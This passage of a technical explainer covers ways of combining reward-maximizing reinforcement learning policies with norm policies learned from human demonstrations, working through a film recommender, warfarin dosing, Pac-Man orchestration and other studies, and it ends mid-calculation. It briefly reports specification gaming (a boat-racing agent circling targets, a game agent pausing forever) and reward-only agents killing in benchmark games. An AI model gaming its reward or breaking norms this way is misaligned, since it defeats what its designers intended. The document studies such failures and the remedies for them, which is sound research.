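# Combining reward-maximizing policies with norm policies learned from human demonstrations

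## What is combined, and why keep the norm apart from the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behavior to collect more of it. The reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, and an agent that pursues nothing else may break norms that the reward leaves out. One remedy is to learn the norms from how people behave and combine what is learned with the reward-seeking part of the system. Researchers have combined them in several ways, which differ in how much task reward the agent gives up and how reliably it follows the norms.

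*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes a film recommender that earns reward when users like its suggestions. A parent who sets up an account for a child gives examples of films the child may and may not watch. The child might love some of the forbidden films, so reward alone would push the system toward recommending them. After the initial examples, the recommender receives ratings but no further information about what is allowed. It therefore has to keep separate estimates of what will earn reward and what the parent would permit, along with an arbitration rule for choosing an action when the two conflict.

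### States, rewards and policies

A state describes the agent's situation, and an action is one of the moves open to it there. For the recommender, the user's profile is the state and each film is an action. A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to a set of action probabilities. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

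r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on, and the discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, defines the value function V(s) as the reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy from there. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose a thriller earns 1 now and nothing later, while the first part of a trilogy earns 0.5 now and 0.5 at each of the next two steps. With γ = 0.9, the thriller has a Q-value of 1 and the trilogy has a Q-value of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405, or about 1.36, so the trilogy is the better choice despite its smaller immediate reward. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent keeps an estimate of each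 Q-value. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took toward the reward received plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state. An agent that learns this way from the task's stated reward alone ends up with the reward policy, π_R.

### Learning from what people do

Norm policies are learned from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from people assumed to respect the norm. The simplest form of imitation learning trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each state. This policy is most reliable in situations like those the demonstrators encountered.

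Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and searches for a reward under which that behavior would be the best thing to do. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard version. The designer picks features of a step that might matter, such as whether the agent harmed something, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm adds up how much of each feature the demonstrations contain, discounting later steps, and compares these totals with those of the policy that a candidate set of weights would produce. It adjusts the weights until the totals are close. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the recovered reward then yields the norm policy, π_C. Unlike copying the behavior directly, this method gives a reward that also applies in states that no demonstrator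 visited. However, many different rewards can explain the same behavior. The algorithm returns several candidate sets of weights, and a designer picks one by inspecting the policies they lead to, so human judgment shapes the norm policy well before any arbitration.

Demonstrations can also serve as a fixed reference point. The designer trains an imitation policy and then measures how far the agent's choices drift from it, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a) and the imitation policy gives that action probability q(a), the divergence in that state is

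KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over the actions.

Take two actions, A and B, and suppose people choose A nine times in ten.

| Agent's probability of A | Agent's probability of B | KL from people's 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The divergence is close to zero if the agent never takes the rare action and large if it always does. If people never chose B, giving B any nonzero probability would make the divergence infinite. The order of the two policies also matters. When the agent chooses each action with probability 0.5, swapping p and q changes the divergence from 0.51 to 0.37. Anchoring is a design that penalizes the agent in proportion to this divergence, so the penalty depends on how rare an action is among people, regardless of why it is rare. People may avoid an action because it is wrong or because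 it never occurred to them.

### Where norm and reward can meet

Noothigattu and colleagues distinguish three points at which a designer can merge the two sides.

- **In the data.** The reward policy generates a large number of its own demonstrations, and the designer mixes them with the norm-abiding ones. Inverse reinforcement learning on the mixture gives one reward, and one policy follows from it.
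- **In the reward.** Inverse reinforcement learning runs on the norm-abiding demonstrations only. The designer adds the recovered reward to the task's own reward and trains a single policy on the sum.
- **In the policy.** The designer trains π_R and π_C separately and adds a component that decides between them while the agent acts.

Noothigattu and colleagues combined the reward and the norm at the policy stage, using a learned orchestrator that picks one of the two complete policies at each step. They tested it on Pac-Man with simulated demonstrators. They chose this stage for transparency, because an observer can always see which policy is in control. A policy trained on a blended reward does not provide this information. They did not claim that combining at this stage earns more reward or prevents more violations.

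All three stages allow for a trade-off weight, a number that sets how much the norm counts. Its direction varies between papers. In the film recommender, 0 means norm only and 1 means reward only, but in the orchestration paper, 1 means norm only. If the merging happens in the data, the designer has to repeat nearly the whole pipeline to change the weight. If it happens in the reward, the designer has to retrain only the final policy. With an orchestrator, the designer has to retrain only the orchestrator, since both policies stay as they are.

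Other designs fit this scheme imperfectly. Ethics shaping and ethical embedding both belong to the reward stage. Ethics shaping adjusts the reward when the agent's action probabilities differ from those in human data, and ethical embedding calculates a weight large enough to give the norm priority. Anchoring spans two stages because it keeps the norm as a complete policy but applies it through a penalty on the reward.

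A fourth possibility leaves training alone and adjusts the agent's choices while it runs. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, take an agent that has already learned to maximize reward and blend its action probabilities with those of a norm model:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_reward(a) + α · P_norm(a)

Here α = 1 means using only the norm policy. If the reward policy gives a harmful action probability 0.8 and the norm policy gives it 0.1, an even blend (α = 0.5) still takes that action 45% of the time. The norm model in this work comes from classifiers trained on labeled scenarios rather than human demonstrations, but the arithmetic would be the same for a norm policy learned from them.

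They tested the method on ten text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark whose scenarios carry labels for killing, deception and similar acts. The reward-only agents averaged 29.7 points, against 12.0 for an agent acting at random, and killed 62% more often than the random agent. Steering against killing reduced killings to about the random agent's level at α = 0.5 and to half that level at α = 1. Averaged over agents steered on different attributes, points fell to 15.6 at α = 0.5 and to 11.9 under full norm control (α = 1), about the same as the random agent's score. An older design that subtracts a penalty for harm during training also killed at about the random rate, but kept 27.7 points. This is likely because an agent penalized during training can find other routes to the points, whereas blending at run time can only reweigh the options already available. Run-time adjustment makes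 the trade-off easy to change, but in these games it lost many points in exchange for compliance.

### The case for keeping both

Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons not to let the norm policy act all the time, even if the demonstrators respect the norm. People may be good at showing what to avoid without being good at the task, and they make mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning may also recover the task's own reward poorly from examples meant to show acceptable conduct. Parts of the domain may be missing from the demonstrations because they are dangerous, or because they are too mundane to justify paying someone to demonstrate them. Finally, an agent with access to both policies may find ways of complying that earn more reward than any demonstrator did. This last reason is a conjecture that will hold in some domains and fail in others. The point about task skill is better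 supported. The MACHIAVELLI agents under full norm control are an extreme example, since their classifiers had learned what to avoid and nothing about how to play.

The argument against using reward alone usually begins with specification gaming, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) lists several cases, including a boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same targets repeatedly and a game-playing agent that paused forever to avoid losing. These agents failed to do the task as meant, and a better-written reward might fix that. Norms raise a further problem because an agent can do its task well and still violate one, as when a film recommender offers a child a popular horror film. Rossi and Mattei compare this with people who like certain foods but follow a doctor's diet, or who want to get home quickly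 but observe the speed limit. In such cases, the limit comes from outside the preference and takes priority over it.

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which animals are easy food and wood is valuable. Agents trained only on the game's reward killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes and exceeded the eight-unit wood allowance by about five units. Reducing violations to near zero lowered the game's return by about 16%. A third norm, against attacking hostile creatures from a distance, produced almost no conflict because the reward-only agents hardly ever did this. A separate norm signal is worth adding only where the norm conflicts with the reward.

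A designer could still write the norm into the reward as a penalty, as Singh and colleagues did by hand. Balakrishnan and colleagues concede that existing algorithms could have handled the limits in their own setting if those limits had been explicit and open to feedback. A learned norm is needed when people can supply only examples.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, also give a philosophical argument for separation. They treat the ordinary reward as the agent's self-interest and morality as an independent standard, since the same action can be best by one and wrong by the other. They conclude that morality needs its own reward function, without which there is no principled basis for calling an action morally right or wrong. They criticize the orchestration work on these grounds because the reward it recovered from demonstrations mixes the game's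 own rewards with penalties for breaking the norm. This shows that training two policies does not guarantee two separate standards. Their criterion concerns when the word "moral" applies, however, and an agent could fail it while committing very few violations.

### Competing objectives or limits

Two framings recur in this literature. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and the designer decides how to trade them off. In the constrained framing, described in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the task is to find the policy with the highest utility among those that satisfy the norms. If the objectives are combined in a weighted sum, a large enough reward can outweigh a violation. A constraint sets a limit that applies however large the reward is, although many versions limit only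 the average number of violations.

In practice the two framings are similar. A common way to train a constrained agent is to subtract a penalty for each violation, raising the penalty while violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. The agent still maximizes a weighted sum, but the designer chooses the acceptable number of violations and the algorithm finds the size of the penalty. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) recommend both framings, arguing that they preserve conflicts between values.

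*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) gives the best available picture of how common each framing is. This systematic review searched seven databases for work published before January 4, 2024, and narrowed 605 hits to 62 papers according to its introduction, or 48 according to its method section. Its tables list 13 papers as multi-objective, 7 as inverse reinforcement learning or a variant of it, 3 as constrained or safe reinforcement learning, and 14 as using standard algorithms. Papers most often build ethics into the reward function, which 22 modify, while 8 modify the policy and some do both. The count of 3 is probably too low for the constrained framing, because the review lists one version of the film-recommender work there and another under standard algorithms.

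Vishwanath and colleagues found few test environments that more than one team had used. Researchers mostly compared their agents with agents that had no ethical component, so the literature up to 2024 contains little direct evidence on whether one arbitration rule combines norm and reward better than another.

The Craftax study is a partial exception, with hand-written penalties instead of learned norms. Singh and colleagues compared weighted sums, an average limit on violations, and an objective that stops crediting reward once an episode exceeds its violation allowance. The methods showed essentially the same trade-off between average return and average violations, but differed in their worst episodes. In the test on killing harmless creatures, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 2.20 kills for the weighted sum, 1.14 for the average limit and 1.04 for the per-episode allowance. The weighted-sum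 agent also earned slightly more reward and killed more often overall, so part of its higher kill count in the worst episodes reflects a laxer setting. The other two methods were matched on return, and the gap between them was small. That gap was much wider in the wood-cutting test, at 3.73 excess units for the average limit against 1.14 for the per-episode allowance, though each setting had only three training runs and one run in that test collapsed.

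## How can learned limits and reward be weighed in one-step choices?

The film recommender makes one-step choices, meaning that its earlier suggestions do not affect the next case. Balakrishnan and colleagues combined its estimates of reward and acceptability in a weighted sum and tested this method on films and drug dosing. The same group later extended the method to sequences of actions.

### Contextual bandits and Thompson sampling

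Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. In each round, the agent sees a context, which is a list of numbers describing the case, and picks one of several options, known as arms. It observes the reward for that arm but not the rewards the other arms would have given. It therefore has to divide its choices between the arm that looks best so far and arms it knows too little about.

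Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not choosing the best arm. If the best arm gives an average reward of 0.8 and the agent picks one that averages 0.5, its regret for that round is 0.3. An algorithm learns successfully if its total regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average loss per round then falls toward zero. With linear regret, the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per round however long it runs.

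Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by randomizing according to how uncertain the agent is. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's value, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) analyzes a version in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of the context's features. The agent estimates the weights from past rounds, and its draws vary less as evidence builds up.

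In the simplest case, the only feature always equals 1. After n tries with a total reward of S, the draws for an arm have mean S/(n + 1) and variance v²/(n + 1), where v is a constant that controls how much the agent explores. Suppose v = 1, arm A has given a reward of 1 in each of four tries, and the agent has never tried arm B. The draws for A have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.45, and those for B have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the agent picks B about 23% of the time. If B then gives no reward in four tries, this falls to about 10%.

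Agrawal and Goyal proved that, with high probability, total regret grows no faster than roughly d^(3/2) · √T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. Running the agent four times as long therefore only doubles this bound.

### Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling

Balakrishnan and colleagues combined two learners of this kind in an algorithm called Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling. The first learns during a teaching phase of N rounds. In each round, the agent sees a context and picks an arm, and a teacher tells it whether that choice is allowed. The teacher only labels the agent's choices and doesn't demonstrate better ones, as in most other designs. The first learner still produces a norm policy, which picks the arm with the highest estimated acceptability.

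The paper's notation for the teacher's signal is inconsistent. In one passage, the signal marks violations and the agent should minimize it, but the algorithm adds the signal to the reward and picks the highest total, which makes sense only if a high value means "allowed". A short companion paper, *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), also has the agent maximize the signal. Below, a high value always means that the choice is allowed.

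The second learner estimates reward during the online phase, which lasts T rounds. For each arm, the agent draws one estimate of reward and one of acceptability, then picks the arm with the highest value of

σ · (estimated reward) + (1 − σ) · (estimated acceptability)

Here σ = 1 means that the agent considers only reward. After each choice, the agent observes the reward and updates its reward estimates. It doesn't update what it learned about the norm in the teaching phase, so the acceptability draws never become less noisy. If the agent was still unsure about an arm when teaching ended, that arm will occasionally look acceptable by chance, however long the agent runs.

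The trade-off weight σ sets how much extra reward an arm must offer to make up for being less acceptable. If one arm is less acceptable than another by a gap g, the agent picks it only if its reward advantage is greater than g · (1 − σ)/σ. This threshold is three times the gap at σ = 0.25, equal to the gap at σ = 0.5, and a third of the gap at σ = 0.75.

Both scores are meant to run from 0 to 1. With perfect estimates, a forbidden arm would score 0 for acceptability and an allowed one would score 1. A forbidden arm's reward score can exceed an allowed arm's by at most 1, so an agent with σ below 0.5 would never pick a forbidden arm while an allowed one was available. Violations at these settings therefore come from errors in the estimates.

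### Two regret theorems

Balakrishnan and colleagues proved two upper bounds on regret. The first compares the agent with an ideal agent that always picks the most rewarding arm, whether or not the norm allows it. In outline, the bound is

σ · (the bound for ordinary Thompson sampling) + (1 − σ) · C · T

where C depends on the size of the contexts and of the learned weights. The first term is sublinear and the second is linear in T. The proof splits each round's loss into two parts. One comes from imperfect knowledge of the reward and shrinks with experience. The other comes from the distance between what the reward favors and what the norm favors, and experience does nothing to reduce it.

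Some linear regret is unavoidable under this benchmark. If the most rewarding arm is forbidden in a tenth of all rounds, an agent that complies will keep losing reward in those rounds. Balakrishnan and colleagues remark that the ordinary Thompson sampling bound returns when the norm policy and the best reward policy are close. An intermediate step of the proof supports this, because it contains the difference between the two sets of weights. However, the final bound replaces that difference with a sum, which stays large even if the two policies agree.

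In the second theorem, the ideal agent used as the benchmark instead maximizes a blend of reward and acceptability, with its own weight σ*. The new bound has one term sublinear in the number of online rounds and another sublinear in the number of teaching rounds.

This stronger guarantee depends on a narrower definition of regret. The ideal agent also gives up reward to comply with the norm, so reward lost through compliance no longer counts as regret. If σ* is above 0.5, some violations don't count either, because the ideal agent also breaks the norm whenever the reward for doing so is high enough. The theorem gives no method for choosing σ*, and neither theorem limits the number of violations.

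The second proof also has a gap. It sums the errors in estimated acceptability over only the teaching rounds, although the agent uses these estimates in every online round and never corrects them. The bound also stays sublinear when σ and σ* are far apart, which cannot be right in general. An agent that follows only reward (σ = 1) could break the norm at a steady rate forever, so its regret against a norm-only ideal (σ* = 0) should be linear. The guarantee is plausible when the two weights match and the teaching was thorough.

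### The film experiment

The film experiment combined real ratings with an invented norm. Balakrishnan and colleagues started from MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings, and kept the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings. They predicted missing ratings from those of similar users. They gave each user a random age, following US census proportions, and made a table of the genres allowed for each of seven age bands. A film was forbidden to a user if any of its genres was not allowed for the user's age band.

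A simulated teacher, not parents, answered the agent's queries using the table. The agent learned the norm on 200 films and then ran for 50,000 rounds on different ones. In each round, the context was a film's genres and the arms were the 100 users, so the agent chose which user to show the film to.

The table gives results after 100,000 teaching examples, averaged over five runs. In the "random" columns, the agent picked arms at random during the teaching phase. In the last column, it used Thompson sampling to look for allowed arms. The masked agent received the rules directly and never considered a forbidden arm.

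| Agent | Regret per round (random) | Violations (random) | Violations (Thompson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.229 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0 (norm only) | 0.277 | 0 | 489 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 4.6 | 542 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 | 734 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 | 2,413 |
| σ = 1 (reward only) | 0.181 | 27,654 | 22,900 |

After random teaching, the agent at σ = 0.75 had the same regret as the reward-only agent but less than a tenth as many violations. Most of the reward-only agent's violations therefore brought it no extra reward. This is probably because the agent had 100 users to choose from, and some permitted user would usually like a film about as much as a forbidden user would.

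Balakrishnan and colleagues write that the agent at σ = 0.25 made no violations and outperformed the masked agent, but their table gives an average of 4.6 violations. The difference in regret between the two agents is also too small to mean much, because the masked agent's regret varied between 0.207 and 0.229 across tests that differed only in how the teaching was done, and that agent does not use the teaching.

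The masked agent is also a weak benchmark. At σ = 0.5, the agent earned about 1,800 more reward in total than the masked agent (0.036 per round over 50,000 rounds). Its 212 violations could have added at most 212, since rewards range from 0 to 1. The advantage would still be about 700 if the masked agent had matched its lowest regret in any test. The masked agent must therefore have missed reward that the rules allowed it to collect.

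### The warfarin experiment

The second experiment used warfarin, a common drug against blood clots that is difficult to dose correctly. The context consisted of 39 features of a patient, such as age, sex and other medication. The arms were a low, medium or high dose, and the agent earned reward for choosing the correct one. Balakrishnan and colleagues then invented two more features, assigned them to patients at random, and assumed that warfarin would seriously reduce the quality of life of anyone who had both. For these patients, the only allowed choice was a fourth arm, "no dose". The experiment again used a simulated teacher.

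The next table gives averages for 20,000 online rounds after 50,000 teaching examples.

| Agent | Regret per round (random) | Violations (random) | Violations (Thompson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.527 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0 (norm only) | 0.732 | 136 | 93 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.523 | 183 | 2,705 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.393 | 4,173 | 4,941 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.368 | 4,989 | 5,049 |
| σ = 1 (reward only) | 0.370 | 5,111 | 5,142 |

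Norm and reward conflict directly in this task, because withholding the drug never earns anything. If a correct dose earns 1, the reward-only agent's regret of 0.370 in the table means it was right for about 63% of patients. It broke the norm in about 26% of rounds. Giving no dose in those rounds would reduce reward by 0.63 × 0.26, or about 0.16 per round, which is almost exactly the difference in regret between the masked agent and the reward-only agent. In the film experiment, the agent could often comply without losing reward by picking another user, but here avoiding a violation nearly always meant giving up reward.

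At σ = 0.25, the agent had about the same regret as the masked agent. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that it made 1,500 mistakes in 20,000 trials after 50,000 teaching examples, while the other agents made nearly 20,000. Neither figure matches their tables, which show 2,705 violations with Thompson teaching and 183 with random teaching, and not many more than 5,100 in any setting. The 1,500 figure is close to the 1,488 listed for Thompson teaching with only 5,000 examples.

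Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 after random teaching increased violations from 183 to 4,173, most of the way to the reward-only level. With accurate estimates, the agent should still have complied at σ = 0.5. One likely cause of the jump is that the norm depends on a combination of two features, whereas the agent estimates acceptability by adding a separate contribution from each. If each feature occurs independently in half the patients, the best estimate of this kind gives a forbidden dose an acceptability of 0.25 instead of 0. The forbidden dose then scores only 0.75 below "no dose" on acceptability, and a dose that is very likely to be correct can overcome that gap. This would explain some of the violations but probably not all.

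The same value of σ also led to very different violation rates in the two experiments. After 100,000 random teaching examples, σ = 0.5 led to violations in 0.4% of rounds with films and 21% with warfarin.

### Why random teaching worked better

Thompson sampling usually learns more efficiently than random choice, so Balakrishnan and colleagues were surprised that random teaching led to fewer violations in the film experiment. They do not explain the result. A likely reason is that Thompson sampling is designed to find a good arm rather than to learn about all of them. Once the agent finds some arms that the teacher allows, it mostly keeps picking those and learns little about the rest. In the online phase, the most rewarding arm is often one it has hardly tested. Random teaching spreads the queries evenly, which gives about 1,000 examples per user in the film experiment.

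The warfarin results fit this explanation. At σ = 0, where the agent only needs to find an allowed arm, Thompson teaching produced slightly fewer violations than random teaching. At σ = 0.25, where the agent also needs to know how unacceptable the more rewarding arms are, Thompson teaching produced far more violations. They rose from 1,488 after 5,000 Thompson examples to 4,714 after 100,000, while violations under random teaching stayed between 164 and 211 throughout. As Thompson teaching continues, the agent probably tries each dose mainly on patients for whom it expects approval, so its data contain fewer and fewer forbidden cases.

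A better approach may be to choose queries for what they reveal about the limits. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting where the agent knows the rewards but has to learn about the constraints with as few queries as possible. The agent aims to identify the best option that satisfies the constraints, and the options it tries along the way don't need to be good. In a driving simulation, the paper's algorithm needed far fewer queries than the alternatives tested.

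### A hard mask or a soft weight

A hard mask removes forbidden arms before the agent compares rewards. This is easy to add if the designer knows the rules. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives the example of a driver whose route must avoid announced road closures. The only change to the algorithm is that it picks the highest draw among the permitted actions.

A mask can also use learned limits. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (Daulton, Singh and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to video uploads at Facebook, where higher quality makes an upload more likely to fail. The limit concerns reliability rather than a social norm, but the problem of weighing it against reward is similar. In each round, the agent draws estimates of quality and reliability for every option. It discards any option whose estimated reliability falls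 more than a fraction α below that of the existing system, then picks the one with the highest estimated quality from the rest. The existing system's choice always passes this test, so at least one option remains.

Daulton and colleagues compared this agent with two other versions on 1,000 artificial problems. The first enforced the limit only on the running total, so it could offset bad decisions with good ones, and at the looser settings it broke the limit in more than 40% of individual decisions. The second required high confidence in every decision and never broke the limit, but it hardly departed from the existing system and earned much less reward. The Thompson sampling agent came close to combining the first version's reward with the second's compliance. It still broke the limit occasionally, since a random draw can make a bad option look safe. It could correct its estimates because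 it observed reliability after every round, feedback that the film recommender does not receive.

Without that feedback, a learned mask can fail in either direction. Suppose the agent discards every arm with an estimated acceptability below 0.5. This removes an arm with reward 0.6 and acceptability 0.45 and leaves one with reward 0.1 and acceptability 0.55. The weighted sum at σ = 0.5 would pick the first arm (0.525 against 0.325). If the two acceptability estimates differ only because of noise, the agent loses most of the reward by using the mask and gains nothing. But using the weighted sum leads to a violation if the difference is real and the first arm is forbidden.

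A mask is therefore the better choice when the limits are known or the estimates are reliable, when a violation is serious, and when some safe option always remains, such as "no dose" for warfarin. A weight suits norms that are a matter of degree. VentureBeat's *IBM researchers train AI to follow code of ethics* describes a demonstration of the film recommender in which parents used a slider to balance ethical principles against the child's preferences. Rossi told the outlet that her team had also tried examples that expressed priorities instead of a yes or no. A slider suits preferences like these, although parents could not tell how many violations a given position allows.

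Limits may also transfer better than weights when circumstances change. In a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues found that preferences learned as constraints were more robust to changes in the scenario than preferences built into the reward. A weight that balances reward and norm correctly in one scenario can be wrong in another where the rewards are larger, while a constraint does not depend on the size of the rewards.

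## How does an orchestrator switch between two policies in a game?

The film recommender's suggestions did not affect one another, but in many tasks each action changes what the agent can do next. An agent may therefore break a norm because of a move it made several steps earlier. To handle such tasks, Noothigattu and colleagues use an orchestrator that chooses between π_R and π_C at every step. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man with a simulated demonstrator.

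### The game and the norm

Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. He earns 10 points for each dot and another 500 for clearing the maze. He loses 1 point with every step, and if he runs into a ghost, he loses 500 points and the game ends. The maze contains two capsules. When Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts become "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and he can eat them for 200 points each.

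The norm in this test is not to eat ghosts. The maze has 97 dots, and Pac-Man can eat each of the two ghosts at most twice, once per capsule. A perfect game would earn 970 points for dots, 500 for winning and 800 for ghosts, minus at least 100 for steps, so the highest possible score is 2,170. An agent that obeys the norm can score at most 1,370.

### Training the two policies

The reward policy, π_R, comes from Q-learning on the game's score. Over 100 games it averaged 1,675.86 points, and its highest score was 2,144.

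To produce demonstrations for the norm policy, π_C, Noothigattu and colleagues trained another agent on the game's score with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. They then replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error, and recorded 100 demonstrations. They write that they would have preferred human demonstrations, which a real application would need because nobody could train such an agent without already knowing the norm.

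The designers then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that would explain these games. The algorithm could assign a weight to each of four events: eating a dot, winning, eating a ghost and losing. Apart from the penalty for each step, only these events affect the game's score, so the designers had already narrowed the search to the right features. As a check, they ran the algorithm on 100 games played by π_R, from which it should recover the game's own reward.

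The table compares the results, with each learned set of weights rescaled so that its absolute values add up to 1,210, as the game's do. This doesn't change the policy, which depends only on the ratios between the weights. Noothigattu and colleagues applied a similar rescaling before using the norm weights. The demonstrator's column is based on the assumption that the 1,000-point penalty applied in addition to the usual 200 points for a ghost.

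| Event | Game's reward | Learned from π_R's games | Demonstrator's reward | Learned from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.2 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 122 | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 249 | −800 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −837 | −500 | −225 |

Noothigattu and colleagues describe the weights learned from π_R's games as almost equivalent to the game's own because both lead to nearly the same best policy. The numbers are quite different, though, and winning gets only a quarter of its true value. The weights learned from the demonstrations have the right signs but exaggerate the norm, with a penalty for eating a ghost worth about 340 dots instead of the demonstrator's 80. This shouldn't affect π_C much, since it would avoid ghosts either way, but it matters once the orchestrator starts adding learned rewards to game points. Knoks and Slavkovik reprint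 the unscaled weight for winning as 0.5507 instead of 0.05507, so the original paper is the better source for checking these figures.

Reinforcement learning on the learned reward produced the norm policy π_C, which averaged 1,268.52 points and 0.03 ghosts per game (three in 100 games). It scored 93% of the maximum for a compliant agent, whereas π_R scored 77% of the maximum for an unrestricted one. π_C already played well because its demonstrator had trained on the game's score and its learned reward still included points for dots and winning. A fully compliant orchestrator could improve on π_C's score by at most about 101 points, or 8%. This is a weak test of the case where demonstrators are poor at the task.

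### One choice per step

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit whose two arms are the policies π_C and π_R. It learns by Thompson sampling, in the following steps:

1. The orchestrator reads the context, which consists of a constant and the distance to the nearest edible ghost.
2. It draws an estimate of how well each policy would score in this context and picks the policy with the higher draw.
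3. Pac-Man makes the move that the chosen policy recommends.
4. The game gives a reward r_R for the move, and the learned reward function gives a second reward, r_C.
5. The orchestrator combines the two into a score and updates its estimate for the policy it chose.

The score is

λ · (r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ) · (r_R + γV_R)

where V_C and V_R are the values of the state that the move leads to. V_C is the learned norm reward that π_C would collect from there, and V_R is the game reward that π_R would collect. At λ = 1 the orchestrator considers only the norm, and at λ = 0 it considers only the game's reward.

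The value terms are necessary because a move with a higher immediate reward can lead to a worse state. Suppose one move eats a dot at the end of a dead end and earns 9 points after the step penalty, while another crosses an empty square and earns −1. If a ghost is about to block the dead end, the state after the first move might have a value of −300, compared with +200 after the second. With γ = 0.9, the first move then scores −261 and the second +179.

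Agrawal and Goyal's regret bound does not apply here because the expected score is not a weighted sum of the context's features. It also depends on how many dots remain and where the dangerous ghosts are, which the context does not include.

### A sudden change in behavior

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each value of λ, then averaged its results over 100 test games. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22, with no intermediate range in which it ate some and left others.

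At moderate settings above this point, the orchestrator learned to start the game with π_R, switch to π_C when Pac-Man eats a capsule, and switch back when the ghosts stop being scared. The agent therefore pursues points freely except when it could break the norm.

The conference version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019), gives the same scores, learned weights and tipping point. Both versions show the orchestrated agent's scores only in a graph, so it is unclear exactly how many more points the agent scored than π_C.

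The change is sudden because eating a ghost always earns 200 points and always carries the same learned penalty, so the value of λ that makes one ghost not worth eating does the same for nearly all of them. In the film experiment, the extra reward from a violation varied from case to case, and violations rose over a wider range of settings. The blended policies of Mujtaba and colleagues also had intermediate results at an even weighting, because blending makes a harmful action less likely but may not rule it out.

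### Calculating the tipping point

The learned weights give a rough prediction of where the change should occur. In its original form, the learned weight for eating a ghost is −0.97059. The sizes of the four learned weights add up to 1.26284, and those of the game's weights add up to 1,210, so rescaling multiplies each learned weight by about 958. The ghost penalty becomes

−0.97059 × 958 ≈ −930

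Considering only immediate rewards, eating a ghost is worthwhile if

(1 − λ) · 200 > λ · 930

The two sides are equal at λ = 200/1,130, or about 0.18, which is slightly below the observed change between 0.215 and 0.22. Eating a ghost would need to be worth between 255 and 262 game points, instead of 200, to match the observed range with the same penalty.

The tipping point depends on the scaling. Without the rescaling, the agent would weigh a penalty of 0.97 against 200 game points and would eat ghosts at any λ below about 0.995. Doubling the learned weights would have moved the tipping point to about 0.10. A setting of 0.22 therefore has no meaning outside this experiment, and a designer working on another task would have to find the tipping point by testing.

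The value terms could explain why the observed change came later than predicted. Suppose an edible ghost stands still, γ is 0.9, and only the points for this ghost count. At each step, π_R would move one square closer to the ghost and π_C one square farther away. V_C is zero because π_C would never eat the ghost, while π_R would, so V_R is 200 when the ghost is one square away, 180 at two squares and 162 at three.

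With the ghost two squares away, the scores are:

- π_R: (1 − λ) · 0.9 · 200 = 180 · (1 − λ)
- π_C: (1 − λ) · 0.9 · 162 ≈ 146 · (1 − λ)

The reward policy scores higher at every λ below 1. Approaching the ghost carries no penalty, because V_C assumes that π_C will take over on the next step and leave the ghost alone. With the ghost one square away, π_R eats it, and the scores become:

- π_R: 200 · (1 − λ) − 930 · λ
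- π_C: (1 − λ) · 0.9 · 180 = 162 · (1 − λ)

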